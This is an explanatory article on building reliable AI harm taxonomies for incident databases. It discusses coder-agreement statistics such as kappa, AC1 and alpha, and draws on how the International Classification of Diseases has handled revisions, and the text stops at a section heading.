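# Designing AI harm taxonomies that remain reliable as systems change

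## What a harm taxonomy does and how coder agreement is measured

A harm taxonomy is a defined set of categories for the damage an event caused. Organisations that track AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system plays a part in causing harm, use these taxonomies to turn incident reports into counts. A coder, who may be a person or a program, reads the record of an incident and assigns categories to it using a codebook, which contains the definitions, the rules for what belongs in each category, and examples. People then add up the results and draw conclusions, for example that harm to children is rising or that most of the damage is financial.

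Those conclusions depend on different coders classifying the same incident the same way, and on each category covering the same kinds of incident from year to year. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, because new kinds of system keep producing incidents that nobody anticipated when writing the codebook. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give the example of a taxonomy organised by technique and written before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall into its "other" category. Redrawing the categories would fix that but break the comparison with earlier years.

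Coders can disagree even when the technology has not changed. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes an emergency bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed with AI-generated legal errors, an example used in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). One careful coder might classify this as reputational harm, since the firm embarrassed itself in front of a court. Another might choose harm to the public interest, since the court received unreliable statements of the law. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), supports both choices because its list of harm types includes reputational harm to organisations and places damage to the rule of law under the public interest.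 A third coder could reasonably choose economic harm, because someone has to pay for correcting the motion.

Suppose the first coder handles all the court filings from one year and the second coder handles the next year's. The database will show a fall in reputational harm and a rise in harm to the public interest, even if lawyers misuse AI exactly as before. Collecting more incidents will not average out the error, because the two coders differ in a consistent direction. Readers cannot detect the error from the published chart. The only way to detect it is to have both coders classify the same records and compare the results.

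### Incident, near miss, hazard, cause, severity

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an incident, which coders must decide before they classify the harm. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must fall into one of four groups: (a) the health of people, including mental health; (b) the running of critical infrastructure; (c) human rights and the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or (d) property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so, such as a near miss, is an AI hazard.

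Atherton and McGregor define an incident in the AI Incident Database as an alleged harm *or near harm* to people, property or the environment in which an AI system had a causal role. They use "issue" for a danger that has not yet led to an incident. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money, and a bank employee steps in just before the transfer, the case is an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The two organisations' totals therefore measure different things.

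The database counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors record a near harm, but they usually do not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage. Routine downtime and wrong answers that nobody relied on do not qualify either. The word "alleged" means that editors record published allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Laws that require companies to report incidents mostly use narrower definitions than the database does.

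The cause of an incident is separate from the harm. Atherton and McGregor have editors use a but-for test to decide whether AI was involved, asking whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause. Coders can describe the cause of an event that passes this test in many ways, such as a fabricated output, a deliberate misuse or a stolen permission, but none of these descriptions establishes who was hurt or how. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion, for example, has one fairly clear cause and at least three arguable harms. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of what harm it did, and argue that a database can usefully hold both.

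A third question is how severe the harm was. Under the OECD definitions, an incident is serious when it involves, for instance, a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It becomes a disaster when it disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave the threshold for "serious" to each jurisdiction, so counts of serious incidents will differ between countries for reasons unrelated to AI.

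The OECD turned these definitions into a form with separate questions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory items include severity, type of harm and the AI system's link to the incident (direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and so on). Each separately coded question of this kind is an axis. Separate axes help because two coders who disagree about the cause of an incident can still agree about the harm.

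They do not remove ambiguity within an axis. For a fake AI-generated video of an election candidate, Perset and Aranda place disinformation and reputational harm to individuals under (c), human rights. They place harm to democratic processes under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under (d), harm to communities, in all others. A coder can therefore defend three of the four letters by citing the official clarifications. That flexibility makes sense in a definition meant to suit many legal systems, but it is likely to make coders disagree when they use the definition as a coding rule. Perset and Aranda describe clear taxonomies for each dimension of harm as a future step.

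### Agreement and validity

Agreement between coders is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity, which is whether the codes match what happened. If a codebook tells coders to record psychological harm whenever a chatbot talks to a teenager, any two coders will agree almost perfectly, but many of their codes will be wrong because plenty of those conversations hurt nobody. Poor agreement does rule out good validity, because when two coders put an incident into categories that exclude each other, at least one of them has made a mistake.

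People sometimes agree on wrong answers, and researchers can count how often when they know the right answer. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right. On the hardest comparisons, where the bars differed by a single pixel, pairs of raters agreed 52 per cent of the time. Based on the reported figures, about 19 of every 100 pairs agreed on the wrong bar.

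Psychological harm can't be measured directly, so coders' labels are usually compared with the judgement of an expert panel, which is more considered than a single coder's but is still a judgement. The difference between consistency and correctness matters more when the coder is a language model, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, a 2026 study of models that score clinical summaries, sensibly tests each model's consistency over five runs and separately compares the models with human experts.

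### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of records to which two coders gave the same code. Its weakness is that coders who pay no attention to the records will also agree some of the time. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, the kappa coefficient:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To get p_e, suppose each coder keeps the same overall rate of "yes" but assigns codes independently of the other. If the two say yes at rates π_A and π_B, then p_e = π_A π_B + (1 − π_A)(1 − π_B). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement that independent coding would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

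In an invented example, two coders each judge whether 100 incidents involved psychological harm. They both say yes to 8 and both say no to 80. They split on the other 12, with each coder alone saying yes to 6. Raw agreement is 0.88. Each coder has said yes 14 times, so chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or 0.50. If the coders instead shared 44 yeses and 44 noes, with the same 12 splits, raw agreement would still be 0.88, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.76.

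| Invented example, 100 incidents | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 8 | 44 |
| Both coders say no | 80 | 44 |
| Only one coder says yes | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.759 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The coders disagree equally often in both columns, yet kappa is a third lower for the rare harm because it measures only agreement beyond chance. With a rare harm, coders who assigned their yeses at random would already agree on about 76 of the 100 incidents, nearly all of them shared noes. That leaves room for only 24 more agreements, and the 12 disagreements take up half of it. With a common harm, chance accounts for 50 agreements, and the same 12 disagreements take up about a quarter of the remaining 50.

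Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60 per cent of the records, even with two coders and two outcomes. In a harm taxonomy with seven or more types, the share of "no" answers is far above 60 per cent for almost every yes-or-no question, because most incidents do not involve any given harm.

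The kappa paradox is less of a paradox than its name suggests, at least for anyone who wants to study the rare harm. Of the 20 incidents that at least one coder flagged in the first column, both flagged only 8. A researcher who pulled the psychological-harm file would get a substantially different set of cases depending on who had done the coding, and the totals wouldn't reveal this because each coder flagged 14. In the second column, both coders flagged 44 of the 56 incidents that at least one of them flagged. Kappa captures this difference, which raw agreement misses.

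### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over it

Many researchers nonetheless find it absurd that 88 per cent agreement should earn a score of 0.50, and the statistician Kilem Gwet devised an alternative in the early 2000s. The coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

AC1 = (p_o − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

and π is the average of the two coders' rates of yes. Gwet's reasoning is that coders do not guess on every record. They are certain about some and flip a mental coin on others, and agreement by luck can happen only where somebody is guessing. Gwet cannot observe how much guessing goes on, so the formula infers it from the balance of the codes: an even split between yes and no suggests more guessing, a lopsided split less. The estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. For the rare harm in the example γ is 0.241 and AC1 comes to 0.84. For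 the common harm γ is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.76, the same as kappa.

The choice of agreement measure can change how reliable the same ratings appear. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that raters making psychiatric diagnoses agreed at least 88 per cent of the time about schizoid personality disorder, and for one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 while AC1 was 0.757.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to the remedy mathematically. If two coders work independently and say yes at the same rate, 2π(1 − π) is the probability that they will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. This reverses the effect of rarity, so for a given level of raw agreement, the score is higher when the category is rarer. In an extreme case they work out, adapted here to the example, two coders each flag 10 incidents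 out of 100 but never the same one. Raw agreement is 0.80, the lowest possible with those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, the same score that the coders in the second column got when they agreed on 44 cases of harm.

Some experimental evidence supports the other side. Zhao and colleagues assembled their bar judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings and varied how evenly the right answers were split. True reliability, which they could calculate because they knew the answers, stayed at about 0.55 throughout, but kappa fell from 0.37 when the answers were evenly split to 0.04 when 99 per cent of them were the same. AC1 missed true reliability by 9 points on average, and kappa missed it by 32. However, Zhao and colleagues found that AC1 did well partly because its errors cancelled out. Its estimate of chance agreement hardly tracked actual chance agreement, which rose with the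 difficulty of the task. Plain percentage agreement, which all of these formulas were meant to improve on, was the best predictor of true reliability.

The two camps disagree about how much agreement on "no" should count. In the bar experiment, people looked at each item and mostly got it right, so their agreement was evidence of skill even when the answer was common. In an incident database, a coder who rarely considers psychological harm will still agree with the other coders on long runs of noes. Vach and Gerke's extreme case shows that AC1 can be high when coders share nothing except those noes. For a category meant to find rare cases, it is safer to risk understating agreement with kappa than overstating it with AC1, and AC1 alone is a poor basis for declaring a definition sound. Publishing the four counts from the table lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

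### How many incidents are enough

A kappa calculated from a sample is an estimate, and it is imprecise for rare harms. A common approximation for its standard error is √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), where n is the number of records. For the rare harm, the standard error is 0.135 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 0.77, so 100 incidents are too few to show whether the coders agree barely more than chance or rather well. For the common harm, the interval is 0.63 to 0.89.

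Rarity is again the cause, because nearly all the information about a rare category comes from the few incidents that at least one coder flagged, here 20. By the same approximation, estimating kappa to within 0.10 either way would take about 160 incidents for the common harm and about 700 for the rare one. For a harm that each coder finds in only 2 per cent of incidents, with kappa still at 0.50, it would take about 4,800, and a database may not have that many.

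Sample-size rules of thumb from other fields can mislead when a harm is rare. *Use of assessment instruments in forensic evaluations of criminal responsibility in Norway* calculated that 42 reports would give enough precision for an expected kappa of 0.7, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. For a harm that appears in 14 per cent of records, the approximation above gives an interval of more than 0.3 on either side with the same sample size and kappa. A team should often add likely cases of the rare harm to its test sample, but kappa then describes the enriched sample and not the database.

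### Krippendorff's alpha and the thresholds

Cohen's kappa compares two coders who have both coded everything. Incident databases seldom work like that: volunteers come and go, and each codes a part of the collection. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of coders and with missing codes. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

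D_o is the disagreement observed between coders within the same records. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the codes were pooled and paired at random. In the rare-harm example, D_o is 0.12. The pool has 28 yeses and 172 noes, so D_e is about 0.242 and alpha is 0.50, which matches kappa. This match is typical. Zhao and colleagues found that alpha and kappa behaved almost identically across all their sessions, so alpha has the same problem with rare categories.

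Alpha is commonly judged against two thresholds, 0.80 and 0.67. In *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, Tegegne, Tu and colleagues (2026) plan to match emergency-service terms to entries in the World Health Organization's current disease classification, and they set out in advance how they will respond to different values of alpha. At 0.80 or above, they will accept the coding as a basis for conclusions. Between 0.67 and 0.80, they will interpret it with caution. Below 0.67, they will re-examine the rules and give the coders more training, and if alpha is zero or negative, they will have everything coded again. Unless agreement is perfect, the coders will also resolve their remaining differences.

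Committing to the consequences beforehand is good practice because it stops a team from deciding that 0.61 is acceptable only after seeing that score. But the thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80 are conventions with no special mathematical significance. The verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa is also a convention. It labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. Researchers have since applied the labels to AC1 as well, which would move the rare-harm coders from "moderate" to "almost perfect" even though their codes are the same. Vach and Gerke argue that the labels should never be used in this way.

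A threshold is also of little use without an interval. The rare-harm kappa of 0.50 falls below the 0.67 threshold, but its interval reaches 0.77, so the test was too small to show whether agreement is adequate. How much agreement is enough depends on how the category is used. Supporting a claim that some harm grew by a tenth in a year requires much closer agreement than helping a researcher find cases to read.

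### Severity scales and incidents with several harms

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement the same. On a severity scale that is too crude: a coder who says "minor" where a colleague says "moderate" is closer than one who says "minor" where the colleague says "severe". Weighted kappa gives each pair of codes a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and compares the total penalty observed with the total expected by chance:

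κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij p_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

where w_ij is the penalty when one coder chooses level i and the other level j, p_ij is how often that happens, and e_ij is how often it would happen if the coders worked independently.

The analyst chooses the penalties, which affect the value of weighted kappa. In another invented set of 100 incidents, two coders agree on 50 minor, 20 moderate and 10 severe cases. They split between minor and moderate on 16 and between moderate and severe on 4, but never between minor and severe. Each coder gives the higher rating in half of each type of split. Unweighted kappa is 0.64. It rises to 0.71 with linear penalties, where a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and to 0.80 with quadratic penalties, where it counts four times as much. Readers of a study that reports a weighted kappa therefore need to know which weights it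 used. Alpha also has a version for ordered categories, in which the distances between levels depend on how often coders use each level.

All of these methods assume that the levels form a single order. The severity item in the OECD reporting framework has five levels (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster), which mix how bad the harm is with whether it has happened. A near miss that could have killed fifty people is a serious hazard, and a small financial loss is an incident. Which of them ranks higher is a policy question, and anyone who computes a weighted kappa on this scale answers it implicitly by setting the penalties for disagreement. Using one axis for whether harm occurred and another for how bad it was or could have been avoids the problem.

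Type of harm raises a different difficulty, because one incident can do several kinds of damage and the OECD framework lets reporters tick more than one box. Suppose one coder gives the Sullivan & Cromwell motion the pair "reputational" and "economic", and another gives it "economic" and "public interest". Scoring this as plain disagreement ignores the shared code. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets, as the number of categories that both coders chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

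J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the coders have one category in common out of the three they ticked between them, so J is 0.33. J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. It is undefined if neither coder ticks anything, so a codebook needs a rule for that case in advance. Averaging J over all incidents gives an overall agreement score.

The average does not correct for chance agreement. If most incidents in a database involve economic harm, two coders who tick "economic" automatically will overlap heavily. One correction is to use 1 − J as the distance in Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed overlap with the overlap of randomly paired codes. Another is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends kappa to records that carry several categories at once by summing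 each category's contribution, but still recommends checking the kappa for each one. In a harm taxonomy, the categories with the worst agreement are likely to be rare or newly added, and those have the least weight in any overall figure.

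## The International Classification of Diseases: revising categories without losing the trend

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its eleventh revision, is the set of categories that countries use to code causes of death and illness. Health officials want to track trends across revisions, so statisticians have had to work out how each one changed the counts. People who maintain AI incident databases face the same problem on a smaller scale and have far less practice with it.

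In 1893 Jacques Bertillon, who ran Paris's statistics office, presented a list of causes of death to the International Statistical Institute. From 1900 governments met about every ten years to revise it. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over with the sixth revision in 1948 and extended the list to cover illness as well as death. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports that the United States used each of the first eight revisions for nine to eleven years and the ninth for twenty. Revisions usually add detail. ICD-9 had about 5,000 categories for causes of death and ICD-10 about 8,000.

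WHO's member states have the final say. They adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026), 132 countries are at some stage of implementing it. A network of about 300 experts from some 70 countries does the detailed work, as Stanfill (2023) described to a US advisory committee on health statistics. Anyone can open an account on WHO's website and propose a new disease, a synonym, a deletion or a move to another part of the hierarchy. Each proposal needs a rationale, and committees check its scientific validity, its effect on the statistics and its usefulness. WHO has processed more than 18,000 proposals. *Health Classifications Update #7* (2025), a bulletin from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), reports over 380 in a single year.

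Stanfill explained that WHO releases minor changes from accepted proposals every year but holds anything that would shift the statistics, such as a new category, for a major release every five years. Analysts therefore know in advance when a trend may break. In 2023 there was no talk of an ICD-12, because WHO intends to keep updating ICD-11 on this schedule. The 2026 release came out on 16 February, and WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) lists refined clinical content, more codes for added detail and updated rules for coding deaths.

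### Coding the same deaths twice

The United States began coding deaths under ICD-10 in 1999, so a comparison of 1998 with 1999 mixes real changes in mortality with changes in coding. To separate the two, Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics used dual coding. They took death certificates from 1996, already coded under ICD-9, and coded them again under ICD-10. Because the deaths are the same both times, any difference in the totals comes from the classification.

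For each cause of death i, they calculated a comparability ratio:

C_i = D_i,ICD-10 / D_i,ICD-9

D_i,ICD-10 is the number of deaths attributed to cause i under the new edition, and D_i,ICD-9 is the number under the old one. A ratio of 1 means the total did not change. Septicaemia, or blood poisoning, had 17,791 deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, so its ratio is 1.1949.

The division makes sense only if both numbers cover the same heading. The centre had published ICD-9 deaths under 72 main headings and planned to publish ICD-10 deaths under 113. One of the old headings combined accidents with adverse effects of medical care, while the new list separates them. Dividing the new accident total by the old combined total would have produced a drop even if accidents were coded exactly as before. The team therefore worked out which ICD-9 codes belonged under each of the 113 new headings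 before dividing.

An analyst can then convert an older figure to the new edition by multiplying it by the ratio. The centre recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, in preliminary figures, 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7 per cent. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio for influenza and pneumonia, 0.6982, gives 64,144. That reduces the fall to 0.7 per cent, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the new edition.

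| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Any mention of Alzheimer's now counts |
| Kidney disease (nephritis group) | 1.2320 | End-stage renal disease moved in from a residual category |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Coders now prefer it to pneumonia; septic shock moved in |
| All cancers | 1.0068 | Gains from pneumonia roughly offset losses elsewhere |
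| Falls | 0.8409 | A fracture with no stated cause no longer counts as a fall |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders now trace pneumonia back to many more conditions |
| Syphilis | 0.6364 | Cases lasting a year or more now count as late effects |

Classifying the same 1996 deaths under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9 also changed the ranking of the leading causes of death. Alzheimer's disease moved from outside the top ten to eighth, and chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

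### Why pneumonia fell and Alzheimer's disease rose

The two editions defined pneumonia in nearly the same way but differed in a rule for choosing among the conditions on a death certificate. The doctor writes the chain of events that led to death in Part I, with the originating condition on the lowest line, and lists other contributing conditions in Part II. Coders normally take the condition on the lowest line of Part I as the underlying cause. Under Rule 3, if that condition is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, they choose that other condition instead.

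ICD-10 applied Rule 3 to pneumonia much more widely. A certificate that lists pneumonia in Part I and a stroke in Part II would often have counted as a pneumonia death under ICD-9, but counts as a stroke death under ICD-10. Deaths assigned to stroke and related diseases therefore rose by about 6 per cent, and most of the added deaths had been classified as pneumonia under ICD-9. Other pneumonia deaths moved to heart disease, cancer, chronic lung disease and septicaemia. Influenza, counted separately from pneumonia, was almost unaffected, with a ratio of 1.0088.

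I think this is the study's most useful finding for anyone who maintains a codebook, because it would be easy to miss.

Pneumonia appears in both lists of categories with much the same name and contents, so a team that compared the lists would have expected no break in the trend. In an AI harm taxonomy, an instruction such as "code only the most serious harm" can also move incidents between categories whose definitions have not changed. The coding rules therefore need edition numbers and dual coding as much as the categories do.

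Deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease rose because ICD-10 loosened the standard of evidence. ICD-9 required a definitive diagnosis, and coders assigned phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" to presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. The change moved more than 10,000 deaths into the category, about 95 per cent of them from presenile dementia.

Some of the breaks were avoidable. Under ICD-10, coders were to count a road death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that the vehicle had a motor, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. US officials decided that an accident on a highway or road could still count, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. Dual coding had revealed the size of the break early enough for them to reduce it, although this meant departing from the international rule. Dual coding also exposed mistakes, such as the errors in coding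 software that caused most of a 9 per cent drop in bacterial sepsis of newborns.

### What a comparability ratio leaves out

A comparability ratio measures only the net effect of a revision, so it can hide movement between categories. Suppose a category has 100 records under the old edition. If 30 leave and 30 others arrive, the ratio is exactly 1, even though 30% of the category's records are new. Lung cancer, with a ratio of 0.9837, lost deaths to more than 15 other cancer categories. Publishing the full table of old codes against new ones would show these movements, and it requires no further coding once the records have been coded under both editions.

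The first ratios, by Anderson and colleagues, also rested on an incomplete sample of 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths of 1996, or 80 per cent. Software did most of the recoding, but it rejected about a fifth of all records, including many for rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery. People had to code those by hand and had finished only 13,703 of more than 450,000 in time. The centre withheld the ratios it considered unreliable. *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, by Miniño and Anderson, describes the later file, in which all but 0.9 per cent of the records have both codes. Some of the remaining gaps exist because the centre had lost the original input files. The maintainers of an incident database could not recode old incidents under a new scheme if they had kept the old codes but not the reports behind them.

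The ratios also don't show whether human coders apply the new rules consistently, because software did the coding. WHO examined that consistency separately for ICD-11 in coding trials.

Even a complete comparability ratio goes out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, doctors increasingly wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on death certificates, and deaths coded to presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Because ICD-10 moved nearly all of these deaths to Alzheimer's disease, Anderson and colleagues estimated that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69. Multiplying the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 by the published ratio of 1.5536 gives about 35,300, but adding the two old categories together gives about 38,400. Using the published ratio would therefore make the difference of about 3,100 deaths look like a sudden rise in 1999. The kinds of incident that AI systems cause change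 faster than the wording of death certificates, so an incident database would do better to code the last year of its old edition under both editions than to use an older, more convenient sample. Anderson and colleagues also left open whether different age groups or states need their own ratios.

A cheaper alternative is a mapping table, which pairs each old code with its nearest new one. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* warns countries against relying on such tables alone, since many codes lack direct equivalents across ICD-9, ICD-10 and ICD-11. A table can also mislead when close equivalents exist. Pneumonia codes have them in ICD-9 and ICD-10, so a table would have predicted almost no change, but the category lost 30 per cent of its deaths. Whether a death stayed in the category depended on what else the doctor had written, which a single code does not preserve. Australia's plan for moving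 to ICD-11 includes both mappings and dual coding studies, according to AIHW.

### Emergency codes and COVID-19

A new disease can appear years before the next revision. ICD-10 therefore reserves a block of codes that WHO can assign at short notice. WHO asks countries to keep the codes beginning with U07 available in their software, so that hospitals and registries can use one as soon as WHO assigns it. WHO used the block for SARS in 2003 and for vaping-related lung disease in 2019.

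WHO's classification committee held an emergency meeting on 31 January 2020 and created the code U07.1 for the new coronavirus disease, which had not yet been named COVID-19. In March, WHO limited U07.1 to cases confirmed by a laboratory test and added U07.2 for cases that a doctor diagnosed from symptoms or exposure when testing was inconclusive or unavailable.

Countries used the two codes differently. Spain recorded about 60,400 deaths under U07.1 in 2020 and about 14,500 under U07.2, so counting only confirmed deaths would have missed 19 per cent of the total. The United States decided not to use U07.2 for deaths, because its death certificates seldom give test results, and put "probable" COVID-19 under U07.1. That code therefore included suspected deaths in the United States but not in Spain, so a fair comparison requires adding Spain's two codes together.

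The split could also distort a trend within one country. Tests were scarce in the first months of the pandemic and common later, so a death that would have been coded U07.2 in March might have been coded U07.1 in November. Counting only U07.1 deaths would make the early wave look too small.

Reserving codes let WHO classify a new disease quickly. The confusion arose because WHO used two disease codes to record how sure the doctor was, which is separate from what the patient died of. In ICD-11, coders can attach a qualifier to a disease code to mark the diagnosis as suspected, probable or confirmed. An AI incident database could likewise reserve a provisional category for a new kind of harm and record separately whether the harm is alleged or established, so that better evidence does not move an incident from one type of harm to another.

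### ICD-11's store of concepts and the lists drawn from it

*Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) describes earlier editions of the ICD as little more than tables of terms and codes. Each disease had one place in the table and a code that reflected that place, so moving a disease meant giving it a new code. For example, ICD-9 classified brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain as a circulatory disease, and ICD-10 moved them to diseases of the nervous system.

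ICD-11 separates each concept from its place in a list. Its underlying store, the Foundation, holds about 70,000 concepts. Each has a name, a short definition and an identifier that WHO will never change. A concept can have several parent categories, so stomach cancer sits under both cancers and diseases of the digestive system.

Statisticians cannot count deaths directly in such a structure, because a death from stomach cancer would appear in two chapters. They need categories that do not overlap and together cover every case. WHO therefore derives separate lists, called linearizations, from the Foundation. For each list, it chooses one parent per concept, cuts the hierarchy off at a certain depth, and adds residual categories for the remaining cases. The main list is used for statistics on death and illness, and others can serve primary care or a specialty such as dermatology.

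Many concepts are too specific for the main list, but coders can record them by combining codes, for instance a cancer code with codes for its exact site and stage. A coder might combine codes for something that already has its own code, which risks double counting or misclassification. ICD-11 includes tables of equivalents that let the software replace such a combination with the single code.

This design would make it easier to regroup harms in an AI taxonomy. If "deepfake of a private person" is a concept with its own identifier, one list can place it under reputational harm for a regulator and another under psychological harm for a health agency. A later edition can move it without recoding the incidents. This works only if coders recorded the specific concept. The design also can't prevent breaks caused by a changed coding rule, such as the one in the pneumonia trend.

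The codes in the lists still depend on position, so moving a category can change its code. *A round up of updates on ICD-11*, from Dx Revision Watch, an independent site that follows the revision, describes a period when WHO accepted new synonyms and corrected descriptions but refused to consider such moves. Chute and Çelik also report that WHO never completed a planned layer of formal definitions, which covers only a little over 3,000 entities. A small incident database could adopt the permanent identifiers and multiple parents without attempting that layer.

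### Cimino's rules and the need for "other"

ICD-11's permanent identifiers follow a principle that James Cimino, a researcher in medical informatics, set out in 1998. His paper *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* listed a dozen requirements for vocabularies that computers use to store medical facts. The requirements remain influential, and SNOMED International goes through them one by one in *Medical Vocabularies*, its training material for people who write terms for the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT.

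Under Cimino's rule of concept permanence, a vocabulary's maintainers may rename a concept or mark it as inactive, but they may not delete it or change its meaning. They can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" once another kind exists, if the old term always meant the implantable kind. They cannot rename "non-A, non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because some patients who received that diagnosis in 1980 may have had something else. The old concept has to stay so that the old records keep their meaning, even if no one uses it for new patients. MedDRA, the vocabulary for side effects of medicines, also keeps its retired terms.

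By this standard, "Alzheimer's disease" in ICD-9 and "Alzheimer's disease" in ICD-10 are two concepts. They have different codes, 331.0 and G30, but a chart that joins them under their shared name hides the difference. Cimino also asks maintainers to document each change and the reason for it. Good reasons include adding a concept, refining one or resolving an ambiguity, but not reusing an old code for something new.

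Another of Cimino's rules, which is harder to follow, is to avoid categories labelled "not elsewhere classified", because their only definition is that nothing else fits. Adding a neighbouring category narrows the residual one without changing its wording, which Cimino calls semantic drift. Suppose an AI taxonomy has 200 incidents a year under "other harm", 80 of which involve emotional dependence on a chatbot. If the next edition gives dependence its own category, "other harm" will fall to 120, and a reader could mistake this for a 40 per cent decline in unusual harms.

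In the US figures, the number of deaths under the heading for all other and unspecified cancers grew by 12.5 per cent under ICD-10, mainly because coders began assigning deaths with two separate primary cancers to a code within that heading. The figures for chronic lung disease changed more. ICD-10 introduced a code for "other specified" chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which had no counterpart in ICD-9, and coders used it for many deaths they had previously put under bronchitis, emphysema or asthma. The number of deaths coded to bronchitis fell by about 60 per cent.

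Even so, a list meant for counting needs residual categories. Without an "other" option, coders will either force an odd case into the nearest named category, which distorts that category, or leave the field blank, which creates an unlabeled residual category. Cimino was writing about vocabularies for recording facts about patients, where a user can choose a broader term and add free text, but statisticians need to assign every death to a category so that the totals add up.

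ICD-11 accommodates both needs by keeping residual categories out of the Foundation. Software adds them to each list as WHO builds it, and Chute and Çelik note that they have meaning only within that list. "Other" in a dermatology list therefore means something different from "other" in the main list, and a trend should not combine the two. The same applies to "other" in two editions of one list if the named categories around it have changed. WHO limits how often this happens by holding new categories for the five-year releases.

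WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* separates "other" from "unspecified" residual categories, and an AI harm taxonomy has good reason to do the same. "Other" is for harms that a report describes but the taxonomy lacks, while "unspecified" is for reports too vague to classify. A growing number of "other" reports suggests that the taxonomy needs a new category. If "unspecified" grows instead, the reports probably need more detail, and changing the categories won't help.

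Analysts can sometimes bridge a change without dual coding by adding categories together. In the chatbot example, "dependence" plus "other harm" still comes to 200 if the new category took incidents only from the old residual category. Often it will take them from neighbouring categories too, because coders who see "dependence" on the list will start using it for incidents they used to call psychological harm. A broader heading may then be steadier than its parts. Under ICD-10, chronic lower respiratory diseases as a whole rose by only about 5 per cent, although bronchitis, which is part of the group, fell sharply. Nearly all of that rise came from outside the group, through the new rule on pneumonia.

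## ICD-11 coding trials: what happens to agreement when the edition changes

Comparability ratios don't measure how consistently people apply a new edition. Hospitals still rely heavily on human coders, and several countries have had their coders try ICD-11 before adopting it.

### The Canadian field trial

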